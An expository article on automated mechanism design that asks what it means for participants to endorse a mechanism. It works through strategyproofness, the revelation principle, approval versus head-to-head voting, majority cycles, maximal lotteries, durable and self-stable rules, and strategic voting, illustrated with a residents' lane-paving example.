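# Automated mechanism design for human endorsement

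## Mechanisms, incentives and the usual design targets

Automated mechanism design uses computation to find the rules of an auction, a vote, a tax or a cost-sharing scheme. It grew out of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works back to rules that would produce it when people act in their own interests. Designers have mostly tried to maximize either the total benefit to participants or the revenue of whoever runs the scheme. In a smaller and newer body of work, designers instead seek rules that the participants approve of, which in practice usually means rules they vote for over some alternative.

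### The parts of a mechanism

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla live on an unpaved lane and are deciding whether to pave it. Paving costs 90. A paved lane is worth 60 to Ana, 40 to Ben and 10 to Carla, and each knows only their own figure. That private figure is the resident's *type*. The *designer*, here the residents' association, has to choose a rule without knowing anyone's type.

Leonid Hurwicz, whose 1960 work began the field, defined a *mechanism* as a game in which participants send messages and a rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007). In the simplest mechanisms, each participant's message is a *report* of their type, which may be true or false. For the lane, the *outcome* is whether to pave it and how much each resident pays.

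*Utility* measures how well an outcome suits a participant. Economists usually define it as the value of the outcome minus the payment, so Ana, who values a paved lane at 60 and pays 30, has a utility of 30. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) calls this assumption "quite unrealistic" because it makes each participant indifferent to risk and to the fate of friends and enemies. For example, it assumes Ana doesn't mind if Carla pays 30 for something Carla values at 10. Ignoring such concerns probably does little harm in a market for advertising slots, but it could do much more when someone asks Ana whether she approves of the rule.

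Suppose now that the association paves if the reports total at least 90, and splits the cost in proportion to them. If everyone is honest, the reports total 110 and Ana pays about 49. If she reports 40, the total is exactly 90, the association still paves, and she pays 40. Ben can reason the same way and report 20. If both do this, the reports total 70 and the association doesn't pave, although paving was worth 110 to the three and would have cost only 90. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives this as a typical case of the problem the field exists to solve: people who would benefit from a joint project understate the benefit to reduce their own contribution.

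### Welfare, efficiency and revenue

*Welfare* is the sum of the participants' utilities. When payments exactly cover the cost, paving yields a welfare of 110 − 90 = 20, compared with zero for leaving the lane alone. Welfare depends only on the total, so it is 20 whether each resident pays 30 or Carla pays the whole 90. A mechanism is *efficient* if it always selects the outcome with the greatest total value net of cost, which here means paving the lane whenever the true values add up to at least 90. Economists also use "efficient" in Vilfredo Pareto's broader sense, for an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Where people can compensate each other in money, both senses lead to the same decision about paving.

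*Revenue* is the sum of the payments, and it is the natural target for a seller. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey of sixty years of the field, gives revenue and social welfare as its examples of what a designer maximizes. Other targets in Vincent Conitzer's chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* include the utility of the worst-off participant and the designer's own preferences, as when an auctioneer cares which bidder gets the item.

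### How a rule can make honesty the best choice

The standard example is a sealed-bid auction of one item. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of setting the price. If the highest bidder wins and pays a price fixed beforehand, bidders have a reason to overstate what the item is worth to them. If the winner pays their own bid, bidders have a reason to understate it. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to do either.

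To see why, take a bidder who values the item at 100 and suppose the best rival bid is 80. An honest bid wins, costs her 80 and leaves her 20 better off. Any other bid above 80 gives the same result, and a bid below 80 loses her the item. If the best rival bid is instead 120, an honest bid loses, and she could win only by bidding above 120 and paying 120 for something worth 100 to her. Her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she has nothing to gain by bidding anything other than her true value. The item also goes to the person who values it most, which makes this *second-price auction* efficient.

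A second-price auction does not maximize the seller's revenue. In an example from Conitzer's chapter, two bidders each value an item at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with equal probability. The chapter's program found a revenue-maximizing auction that withholds the item whenever both bids are below 0.5. Adding a minimum price of 0.5 to a second-price auction allocates the item in the same way and raises the seller's average revenue from 0.30 to 0.47. However, the item then goes unsold 16 percent of the time, usually when at least one bidder values it above 0.

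In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out a form of the second-price idea that applies to the lane. With equal shares of 30, paving is worth +30 to Ana, +10 to Ben and −20 to Carla after each pays their share. The association paves if the reported net values sum to zero or more, and any resident whose report changes the decision pays an extra charge equal to the loss that the change causes the other two. Without Ana, the sum would be −10 and the association would not pave, so she pays 10 on top of her 30. Ben and Carla don't change the decision, so they pay nothing extra. Ana's report can change the decision but not the size of her charge, so honesty is again her best choice. The scheme has drawbacks. The association collects 100 for a job costing 90, and it cannot simply hand the surplus back without giving the residents new reasons to misreport. Carla also pays 30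 for a benefit of 10.

A more cautious rule is to pave only if all three residents report a value of at least 30, and split the cost equally. No resident can lose under this rule or gain by lying, but the lane stays unpaved because Carla values paving at 10. *Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks* (Wang and Guo, 2020) calls this the conservative equal costs mechanism and identifies a condition on the distribution of values under which it is the best rule with both of those properties. The table compares these rules with a simple majority vote on paving with the cost split equally.

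| Rule | Decision | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Carla's utility | Welfare | Can a resident gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to reports, if all are honest | Pave | 10.9 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 20 | Yes |
| Equal shares with the extra charge | Pave | 20 | 10 | −20 | 10 | No |
| Equal shares, all must agree | Do not pave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Equal shares, majority vote | Pave | 30 | 10 | −20 | 20 | No |

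The majority vote looks good here partly by luck. If the residents valued the lane at 35, 35 and 5, two of them would vote to spend 90 on a lane worth 75. If they valued it at 80, 25 and 25, two would vote down a lane worth 130. A cleverer rule would not remove the difficulty in general. As Conitzer's chapter explains, even in quite simple settings no mechanism can always choose efficiently, collect exactly the cost, leave every participant willing to take part and also make honesty the best choice.

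### Strategyproofness and Bayesian incentive compatibility

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is each participant's best choice, and the term has a stronger and a weaker sense. In the stronger sense the mechanism is *strategyproof*: honesty is best whatever the others report. Write $u_i(x, r_{-i})$ for participant $i$'s utility, judged by their true type $v_i$, when they report $x$ and the others report $r_{-i}$. Strategyproofness requires

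$$u_i(v_i, r_{-i}) \ge u_i(b_i, r_{-i}) \quad \text{for every true type } v_i, \text{ false report } b_i \text{ and set of other reports } r_{-i}.$$

*Bayesian incentive compatibility* asks only that honesty be best on average, when the others are honest too and one knows how likely each of their possible types is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(v_i, v_{-i})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(b_i, v_{-i})\right],$$

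where the average runs over the others' true types $v_{-i}$.

An example in Conitzer's chapter illustrates the difference. Two people are considering a bridge that costs 6. The first values it at 1 (probability 0.4) or 10 (probability 0.6), and the second at 2 (probability 0.6) or 11 (probability 0.4). Neither may pay more than the value they report. Building the bridge is efficient unless both values are low.

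No strategyproof mechanism can do that. When the first person reports a low value, they pay at most 1. If the bridge is still built because the second person's value is high, a first person with a high value could report a low one and also pay at most 1. To remove the incentive to lie, the mechanism can charge the first person no more than 1 when both values are high. Likewise, it can charge the second person no more than 2. Together they pay at most 3, but the bridge costs 6. The one compromise in the best strategyproof mechanism that the chapter's program found is that it builds the bridge with a probability of about two thirds when only the second person's value is high.

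With the weaker requirement, the program found a mechanism that always builds the bridge when it should. If the second person has a value of 11 and reports it honestly, her utility is 5 when the other person's value is low and 5.67 when it is high, for an expected utility of 5.4. If she claims a low value, she gets 0 in the first case and 9 in the second, which also gives an expected utility of 5.4. She therefore has no reason to lie unless she learns that the other person's value is high, in which case lying would raise her utility from 5.67 to 9. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that strategyproofness holds even when the other participants behave irrationally and even when nobody knows the probabilities. However, it often lowers welfare, and in this example it means that the bridge sometimes isn't built when it should be.

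### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* is the result that, for any mechanism whose participants misreport to their own best advantage, some mechanism that makes honesty best produces the same outcomes. A designer can therefore consider only mechanisms that make honesty best without ruling out any good outcomes.

Conitzer and Sandholm explain this with an "interface layer" between the participants and the original mechanism. Suppose that under the proportional rule Ana's best report, given how the others behave, is 40 when her true value is 60. If a go-between takes her true value and submits 40 for her, the outcome is the same as before. Ana has no reason to deceive the go-between, since lying could only make it submit a different figure, and 40 was already her best. If every resident has a go-between, together they and the original mechanism form a new mechanism in which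 everybody reports honestly.

Allan Gibbard proved the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it to the Bayesian case in 1979. The principle greatly reduces the designer's work, because the search can leave out every mechanism in which people would lie. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that one mechanism often has several equilibria (sets of reports in which no participant would gain by changing only their own), and some may be much worse than the one the designer intended. The equivalence also covers only outcomes. A resident might well prefer a plain vote to a go-between that understates her wishes for her own good, even if both led to the same lane at the same price.

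### From hand-made to computed mechanisms

For about forty years, designers worked by hand, guessing at a good rule and then proving it was good. This produced a small number of famous results: William Vickrey's second-price auction in 1961, the mechanisms of Clarke and Groves by 1973, and Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction in 1981. Myerson's result covers a single item, and in 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues still described the case of two bidders and two items as only partly solved.

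In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design a separate mechanism for each case. The designer supplies the participants, their possible types, the probability of each type and an objective, and the computer returns the incentive-compatible mechanism that scores best on that objective. A mechanism made for one case need not work in any other, so it can sometimes avoid impossibility theorems, including those about voting, that apply to rules meant for all preferences. In their survey *Automated Mechanism Design*, Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025) trace the field from this early work, which used linear programs, to neural networks that learn a mechanism from sampled participants. They knew of no important mechanism in use that had come from the most general of these methods.

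Neural networks brought more flexibility and weaker guarantees. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe incentive compatibility in such systems as "learned—but fragile". The design targets have changed less than the methods. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits a trained auction network and measures quantities including revenue, welfare and regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting.

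The choice of target matters because a program will exploit anything the designer leaves out of it. Conitzer's chapter gives the example of a divorcing couple with one painting. Each spouse has a one-in-five chance of being deeply attached to it (a utility of 100 for getting it) and is otherwise lukewarm (a utility of 2). Joint ownership gives each of them half the utility of sole ownership. The program searched for the strategyproof rule with the greatest expected welfare and no payments, and it returned a rule that always gives the husband the painting. Permanent joint ownership is also strategyproof and has the same expected welfare, 21.6, so the designer's measure doesn't distinguish the two rules, even though the first never gives the wife a share. Under the weaker, Bayesian requirement, the program found a rule that burns the painting whenever both spouses report a deep attachment,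 and expected welfare rose to about 32.5.

The couple would be unlikely to vote for that. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences remarks, people with the power to choose an institution will not necessarily choose an efficient one. Tacchetti and colleagues review experiments in which researchers trained neural networks to propose ways of sharing money that human players would vote for. But a vote on a mechanism is also a report, and people can cast it insincerely, just as Ana can understate what a paved lane is worth to her. What changes if the designer wants participants to approve of the mechanism?

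## Deciding what counts as endorsement

An *endorsement objective* scores a mechanism by how many participants approve of it. Before a program can maximize votes, the designer has to decide what participants are approving, what they compare it with, when they vote and how many votes are enough. Each choice can change which mechanism scores highest.

### Approving an outcome or approving a rule

Ana might want the lane paved and still object to the way the residents' association decided on it. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, allow for this by defining a decision as a combination of the participants' reports $V$, a rule $R$ and the outcome $y = R(V)$. Each participant $i$ has a set $D_i$ of decisions they would accept. The designer then picks the feasible decision that the most participants accept:

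$$\max_{R,\; y = R(V)} \; \big|\{\, i : (V, R, y) \in D_i \,\}\big|.$$

The running example is a group of friends choosing a restaurant. A *consequentialist* cares only about where they eat, and an *absolute proceduralist* cares only about how they choose. Some friends insist on both a good rule and a good restaurant, while others are content with either.

In the lane example, suppose Ana will accept any decision to pave, Ben will accept whatever a majority vote decides, and Carla will accept either a majority vote or an unpaved lane. If a majority votes for paving, all three accept the decision. If the association orders the same paving at the same price without a vote, only Ana does. The payoffs are identical, so a designer who measures only welfare would rate the two cases equally.

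Ben might be less strict and accept the order because a majority would have voted for it anyway. Abramowitz and Mattei call such a participant *implementation-indifferent*. The distinction matters most when people cannot see the rule. Several rules can produce the same outcome from the same reports, so two people with identical standards may disagree about whether to accept a decision because they believe different rules produced it.

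### Passing a threshold or beating a rival

Suppose from here on that participants judge a mechanism only by their own payoff, and let $u_i(M)$ be participant $i$'s utility under mechanism $M$. One option is to ask each participant for a yes or a no. If $c_i$ is the lowest utility that participant $i$ finds acceptable, the share who approve is

$$A(M) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[u_i(M) \ge c_i\big],$$

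where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The other option is to ask participants to choose between $M$ and a *rival mechanism* $R$. Counting a tie as half a vote, $M$'s share is

$$W(M, R) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbf{1}\big[u_i(M) > u_i(R)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[u_i(M) = u_i(R)\big] \Big).$$

Counting approvals and holding a direct contest can favor different rules. On the lane, the proportional rule gave Ana, Ben and Carla utilities of 10.9, 7.3 and 1.8 when all were honest, and a majority vote gave them 30, 10 and −20. If residents approve of anything that leaves them no worse off, the proportional rule gets three approvals and the majority vote gets two. In a direct contest between the two, the majority vote wins two to one, because Ana and Ben both do better under it.

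Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, used the second option to train a neural network that shares out money in an investment game. Four people played ten rounds under one mechanism and ten under another, then voted on which they wanted to play again. The researchers considered it infeasible to ask people what a mechanism should do in every possible situation, but people could easily compare two games they had just played. They did not tell the players how either mechanism worked, so players could judge each one only by what it had done in those games. A vote for one mechanism is a vote against the other, so $W(M,R) + W(R,M) = 1$. The contest is therefore a symmetric constant-sum game between the two mechanisms.

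### Voting before or after people know their position

Economists distinguish three moments at which someone can evaluate a mechanism. *Ex ante*, participants do not yet know their own types. At the *interim* stage they know their own types but not the others'. *Ex post*, they know the outcome. If $v$ is the list of everyone's types and $v_i$ is participant $i$'s own, the utilities that they compare when they vote are

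$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(M, v)\big]}_{\text{ex ante}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(M, v) \mid v_i\big]}_{\text{interim}}, \qquad \underbrace{u_i(M, v)}_{\text{ex post}}.$$

Suppose the association proposes to pave the lane and draw lots for which resident pays the whole 90. Leaving the lane alone gives everyone 0. Ex ante, the residents know that one of them will value a paved lane at 60, one at 40 and one at 10, but not which resident will have which value. The table gives their expected utilities at that point, once they know their own values, and after the draw has picked Ana to pay.

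| When they vote | Ana | Ben | Carla | Votes for the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3 |
| Interim | 30 | 10 | −20 | 2 (Carla against) |
| Ex post, if Ana pays | −30 | 40 | 10 | 2 (Ana against) |

Ana and Carla switch sides between the second and third votes, although the proposal is the same. The vote in the investment game combines two of these moments. Players had already seen how they fared under each mechanism, but the winning mechanism would also be used in a third game for real money, so they had reason to think about how they would fare under it next.

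The same distinctions apply to efficiency. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six versions of it, which differ in when people evaluate their welfare and whether the designer has to give them a reason to be honest.

### Average share, majority or unanimity

A mechanism usually serves many groups, and the designer has to combine their votes. If $W$ is the share of votes that $M$ wins in a randomly chosen group, three natural targets are

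$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[W]}_{\text{average share}}, \qquad \underbrace{\Pr\big(W > \tfrac{1}{2}\big)}_{\text{chance of a majority}}, \qquad \underbrace{\Pr(W = 1)}_{\text{chance of unanimity}}.$$

One mechanism might win two votes out of three in every group, while another wins all three votes in half of the groups and one vote in the rest. Both win two thirds of the votes on average, so a program that maximizes the average share would rate them equally. But the first always wins a majority and is never unanimous, while the second is unanimous in half of the groups and fails to win a majority in the others. Abramowitz and Mattei focus instead on the lowest acceptance rate across all the situations a mechanism might face. By that standard the first does better, with two thirds against one third, though the same person could still lose every time.

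Unanimity protects that person by giving everyone a veto. Economists often build this veto in as a *participation constraint*, which requires that each participant do at least as well under the mechanism as without it. But Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, point out that a veto can reveal something about the person who casts it, and so change how the others act afterwards. In one of their examples, firms vote on whether to form a cartel, and a single veto keeps them competing. A low-cost firm gains least from the cartel. If its veto convinces the others that its costs are low, they will expect it to produce a lot and will cut their own output, which makes competition more attractive to the vetoing firm.

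In another of their examples, the opposite happens. By vetoing a proposed way of setting a price, a seller signals that she values the item highly. The buyer then becomes less willing to pay for arbitration, which makes refusing the proposal worth less to the seller. Cramton and Palfrey call a mechanism *ratifiable* if a unanimous vote for it is an equilibrium even when people draw reasonable conclusions from a veto. Checking each participant's payoff under the status quo is therefore not always enough to predict a unanimous vote.

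### How votes differ from welfare

Suppose one mechanism gives three participants payoffs of (12, 3, 3) and a second gives them (0, 4, 4). The payoffs total 18 under the first and 8 under the second. The second still wins a vote two to one, because two participants each gain 1 from it and only one loses 12.

When welfare is the target, the designer adds up the differences between the two mechanisms. When votes are the target, the designer adds up only their signs:

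$$\sum_i \big[u_i(M) - u_i(R)\big] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big[u_i(M) - u_i(R)\big].$$

With the second mechanism as $M$ and the first as $R$, the sum on the left is −12 + 1 + 1 = −10 and the sum on the right is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Raising the first participant's 12 to 1,200 would not change any votes.

The result also depends on the rival mechanism. The mechanism that pays (12, 3, 3) loses to (0, 4, 4) but would win all three votes against (0, 2, 2). A 70 percent vote share therefore means little unless the reader knows what the rival was.

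One argument for ignoring intensity is that utilities are hard to compare between people. To add them up, the designer has to measure them on a common scale and decide how much Ana's 12 should count against Ben's 1. Money offers a scale, but the same sum may matter far more to a poor participant than to a rich one. A vote requires only that each person can tell which mechanism is better for them.

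A designer who can move money between participants can also use a higher total to win votes. Taking 4 from the first participant and giving 2 to each of the others changes (12, 3, 3) into (8, 5, 5), which beats (0, 4, 4) unanimously. But (8, 5, 5) loses two to one to (0, 9, 9), which has the same total of 18, and (0, 9, 9) loses two to one to (4, 14, 0). Every division of the 18 loses to another that takes one person's share and splits it between the other two.

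### When no mechanism is most endorsed

The smallest version of this problem needs three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Participants 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, participants 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and participants 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. Each mechanism beats one of the others two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so none is the most endorsed. This is a *majority cycle*. A program that kept replacing its current mechanism with one that beats it could go from X to Y to Z and back to X forever. Participants may also gain by voting insincerely in such a case, as the next section discusses.

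The designer can avoid the cycle by fixing the rival in advance, but then the choice of rival determines the winner. Y does best against X, Z does best against Y, and X does best against Z. Yes-or-no approval also avoids cycles, because it scores each mechanism separately. It can still produce ties. If each person approves any mechanism that gives them a payoff of at least 2, all three mechanisms get two approvals.

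Germain Kreweras and later Peter Fishburn proposed choosing at random instead, with probabilities that no single alternative can beat on average. Let $g(A, B)$ be the number of votes for $A$ minus the number for $B$ when the two compete. A *maximal lottery* gives each mechanism $A$ a probability $p_A$ such that

$$\sum_A p_A \, g(A, B) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } B.$$

In the example, every contest has a margin of one vote. Against X, the lottery gains a vote when it draws Y and loses one when it draws Z, so the condition is $p_Y \ge p_Z$. Against Y it is $p_Z \ge p_X$, and against Z it is $p_X \ge p_Y$. All three can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the lottery draws each mechanism with probability one third.

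Every finite set of mechanisms has at least one maximal lottery. This is because $g$ defines a symmetric zero-sum game, like the contest between mechanisms in the investment game, and John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has an optimal mixed strategy. If one mechanism beats all the others, the lottery picks it with certainty.

The lottery is a fair answer to the cycle, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of approval. Like any method based on votes, it ignores how strongly participants prefer one mechanism to another. If X paid participant 1 a hundred times as much, each mechanism would still have a one-third chance. The lottery also balances the participants' preferences only until the draw. If it picks X, two of the three participants would rather have Y and will vote for it if they can.

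### Durable decision rules

Participants who live under a mechanism may get that chance. Holmstrom and Myerson studied which rules can withstand it when people already know their own types. They gave an example in which everyone may reject a rule that is efficient among the incentive-compatible ones. The following case is similar.

Ana and Ben are choosing a surface for the lane. Ana is equally likely to be either of two types, and so is Ben.

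| Type | Asphalt | Brick | Cobbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she likes asphalt | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, if she likes cobbles | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben, if he mildly dislikes cobbles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, if he strongly dislikes cobbles | 2 | 1 | −8 |

Their rule is that Ana gets her favorite surface unless Ben reports a strong dislike of cobbles, in which case they use brick. Neither can do better on average by lying. If Ben's dislike is mild, his expected utility is 1 whether he tells the truth (and gets asphalt or cobbles with equal chances) or exaggerates (and gets brick for certain). No other incentive-compatible rule gives the two a higher expected total.

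Now suppose Ana likes asphalt, and a neighbor suggests dropping the rule and laying asphalt. Ana's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and Ben's rises from 1 to 2 whichever type he is, so both vote for the change. If Ana instead likes cobbles, she votes against it, which reveals her type to Ben. If he can still choose his report, he will claim a strong dislike even if it is only mild, because brick is worth 1 to him and cobbles are worth 0. The rule was efficient but depended on Ben not knowing Ana's type, so it stops working once her vote reveals it.

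In a vote of this kind, an alternative replaces the existing rule only if everyone votes for it. Holmstrom and Myerson call an incentive-compatible rule *durable* if, for every alternative, the vote has an equilibrium in which the participants are certain to keep the rule. The definition excludes equilibria in which people vote against a change they would welcome merely because they expect someone else to block it. Holmstrom and Myerson proved that efficient, durable rules exist.

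Durability is a weak form of endorsement, since it requires only that one such equilibrium exist. Suppose two people are each equally likely to be one of two types, and the existing rule always picks a safe option that gives each of them 2. A risky option gives each of them 3 if their types match and 0 if they don't. A new rule that picks the risky option only when their reported types match would give each an expected payoff of 2.5 if both were honest. But if each expects the other to report at random, the new rule's expected payoff is only 1.75, so both vote to keep the existing rule, even though they would do better under the new one with honest reports.

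Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, use a stricter test, which an existing arrangement passes only if no group of participants has an equilibrium that replaces it. They also assume that the proposal does not come from a participant, because making one would reveal something about the proposer's type. This is a strong assumption for describing people who propose changes to their own rules. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, reformulated durability in terms of when people commit to a mechanism, and found that some bargaining rules still allow efficient results.

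### Self-stable constitutions

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules would survive if people used those same rules to amend them. A rule is a number $s$: a proposed change passes if at least $s$ of the $n$ voters support it. Voters do not yet know which side they will be on when a question comes up, but each knows how likely they are to favor change, and prefers the rule that gives them the best chance of getting their way. If $U_i(s)$ is that chance for voter $i$, the rule $s$ is *self-stable* when

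$$\big|\{\, i : U_i(s') > U_i(s) \,\}\big| < s \quad \text{for every other rule } s'.$$

In other words, no other threshold attracts the $s$ votes needed to adopt it.

People need to vote on the rule before they know which side they are on. After that, a vote on a rule that requires at least a majority makes no difference, because any group large enough to change the rule is already large enough to win under it.

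If all voters are equally likely to favor change and their number is odd, simple majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if each voter has a 99 percent chance of preferring the status quo. However the vote splits, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, so each wants the larger group to win.

With more varied voters, there may be no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, whose chances of favoring change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. The first three voters like a threshold of 2 best, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4. If the threshold is 2, the last two voters have enough votes to raise it to 3, but if it is 3, the first three have enough votes to lower it to 2. Thresholds of 1, 4 and 5 aren't self-stable either.

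Many constitutions require a different majority for amendments than for ordinary decisions. Such a constitution is a pair $(s, S)$, where $s$ is the number of votes needed for an ordinary decision and $S$ is the number needed to change $s$. It is self-stable if, for every alternative $s'$, fewer than $S$ voters prefer $s'$ to $s$. At least one self-stable constitution always exists, because simple majority rule with unanimous consent for amendments qualifies. Its self-stability is weak evidence of approval, though, because one contented voter is enough to keep the rule in place.

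The more familiar combination of majority rule with a two-thirds requirement for amendments can fail. In a group of 16, suppose five voters each have a 1 percent chance of favoring change and eleven each have a 99 percent chance. The eleven would like ordinary changes to pass with only six votes. They make up just over two thirds of the group, so the group would vote to replace majority rule even though it gives the highest total expected utility.

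California is a real example of an unstable pair. Until 2000, school bond and tax measures needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. That year, 53.4 percent of voters approved Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55 percent.

These results apply to votes between two options, with equal voting weights, a fixed population and preferences that are independent of one another. Barberà and Jackson say they are trying to explain which constitutions last, not which are better.

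### Self-selective rules

Semih Koray proposed a more demanding test in 2000. Suppose people have to choose one of several alternatives and also the voting rule for choosing it. If they know each other's preferences, they can work out which alternative each rule would select, and rank the rules by how much they like the results. A rule is *self-selective* if it chooses itself when applied to those rankings.

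Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives an example in which the Borda count selects a dictatorship over itself. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. Two voters rank five alternatives in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Alternative b wins with 9 points to a's 8. The three voters then use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and a rule under which the first voter decides everything. The first voter would pick a, which two of the three prefer to b, so those two rank the dictatorship higher. With only two options, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote, so the dictatorship wins.

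Koray proved that this failure is general when there are at least three alternatives. Among rules that treat all alternatives alike and choose any alternative everyone ranks first, only dictatorships select themselves for every set of preferences and against every finite set of rival rules.

Koray and Slinko think the test is too strong, because a rule has to beat rivals that no society would consider using. They restricted the rivals to rules that always choose a Pareto-efficient alternative. One more kind of rule then passes the test, but it picks the efficient alternative that a particular voter likes least, which most people would be unlikely to endorse. Barberà and Jackson avoid the impossibility with a weaker test, in which voters compare only two options at a time and the existing rule only has to be undefeated.

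A weaker version of Koray's test, applied to one set of preferences at a time, has the opposite problem of passing too many rules. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, 19 voters choose among four alternatives, and four rules each pick a different winner: the Borda count, plurality voting, plurality with a runoff, and any rule that always elects an alternative that beats every other head to head if there is one, as there is here. When the voters use any one of these rules to choose among the four rules, it selects itself.

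Koray's test also assumes that voters care only about which alternative wins this time. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy on voters who judge rules by their intrinsic merits and might object to a dictatorship that would benefit them. They suggest that a future theory might combine the two approaches. Because the test takes everyone's true preferences as known, it doesn't show whether people would report them honestly.

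## Finding out whether honest voting can be guaranteed

Someone who lives under a mechanism and also votes on it can be dishonest in three ways. Ana can understate what a paved lane is worth to her when she reports her preferences to the mechanism. She can vote against the mechanism she prefers when she chooses between mechanisms. If a program will use the votes to train its next mechanism, she can also vote to steer what it learns. The first two kinds of dishonesty are possible even when the mechanisms on offer are fixed. The third raises separate problems because the options are still changing.

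Economists apply the term "incentive compatible" to a mechanism or to the ballot that chooses one, because both turn participants' messages into outcomes. An endorsement objective only scores mechanisms, so the term doesn't apply to the objective by itself. Two designers could both want the mechanism with the most support, but one could use a ballot that makes honesty the best strategy while the other uses one that rewards lying. Whether a ballot can guarantee honest voting depends largely on how many options it contains.

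### Choosing between two mechanisms

Suppose $n$ participants choose between mechanisms $M$ and $R$. Let $p(k)$ be the probability that the group ends up with $M$ when $k$ people vote for it. If $k$ of the other participants vote for $M$, then participant $i$ can leave the total at $k$ or raise it to $k+1$. Voting for $M$ instead of $R$ changes $i$'s expected utility by

$$\big[p(k+1) - p(k)\big]\,\big[u_i(M) - u_i(R)\big].$$

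If extra votes never reduce $M$'s chances, the first bracket is zero or positive. A participant who prefers $M$ is then never worse off voting for it, whatever the others do, and the same reasoning applies to someone who prefers $R$. Honest voting is therefore a *dominant strategy*, as strategyproofness requires.

Under majority rule, the first bracket is zero unless the participant's vote affects the result. With three voters, a participant's vote decides the result only when the other two disagree. A false vote therefore either has no effect or selects the mechanism the voter likes less.

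The designer can also choose a mechanism at random, with probability equal to its share of the votes, so $p(k) = k/n$ and the first bracket is always $1/n$. In a group of four, a player who would earn 8 more under $M$ gains 2 on average by voting for it, however the others vote. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022) used this ballot so that players had "no opportunity to vote strategically". The random ballot gives a stronger incentive to vote honestly than majority rule, under which a careless or spiteful vote usually doesn't lower the voter's earnings. However, a mechanism with three votes out of four still loses a quarter of the time.

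Both arguments assume that participants care only about which mechanism the group gets, and that the vote has no other consequences. Neither argument addresses whether votes are accurate, and someone who misjudges which mechanism will suit them can honestly vote for the wrong one.

People can have a reason to misreport even when the mechanism and the ballot on whether to keep it are each strategyproof on their own. Suppose a residents' association paves only if all residents agree, a rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting. The residents try this rule on a small repair and then vote on whether to replace it with majority rule. Ana would gain 5 from the repair, and she expects to gain 30 from later projects under majority rule. If she misreports and vetoes the repair, she gives up 5 but may convince Ben that nothing will ever get done while everyone has a veto. She can then vote honestly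 for majority rule.

### Voting in rounds

With three mechanisms, holding a series of two-way votes doesn't preserve the guarantee of honest voting that holds with two. The mechanisms X, Y and Z from the earlier majority cycle, which give the three participants payoffs of (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), are a counterexample.

Suppose X meets Y and the winner meets Z. If everyone votes honestly, participants 2 and 3 choose Y over X, and then participants 1 and 3 choose Z over Y. Participant 2 gets a payoff of 1, the worst possible. If participant 2 votes for X in the first round instead, X beats Y. X then beats Z with the votes of participants 1 and 2, and participant 2 gets a payoff of 2.

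| Participant 2's first vote | First round | Second round | Participant 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y (honest) | Y beats X | Z beats Y | 1 |
| X | X beats Y | X beats Z | 2 |

Honest voting is still best in the second round, when only two options remain. But in the first round, participants also choose which mechanism will face Z. Y would lose to Z and X would not, so a first-round vote for Y helps Z win.

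Participant 2 would need to know something about the others to see this. If participant 3 for some reason supported Y against Z, participant 2 would get a payoff of 3 from an honest first vote and only 2 from the false one. No first-round vote is best in every case, so participant 2 has no dominant strategy.

When everyone votes honestly in this example, the mechanism that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. A designer who asks the same people to compare the current mechanism with one challenger after another is holding this kind of sequential vote.

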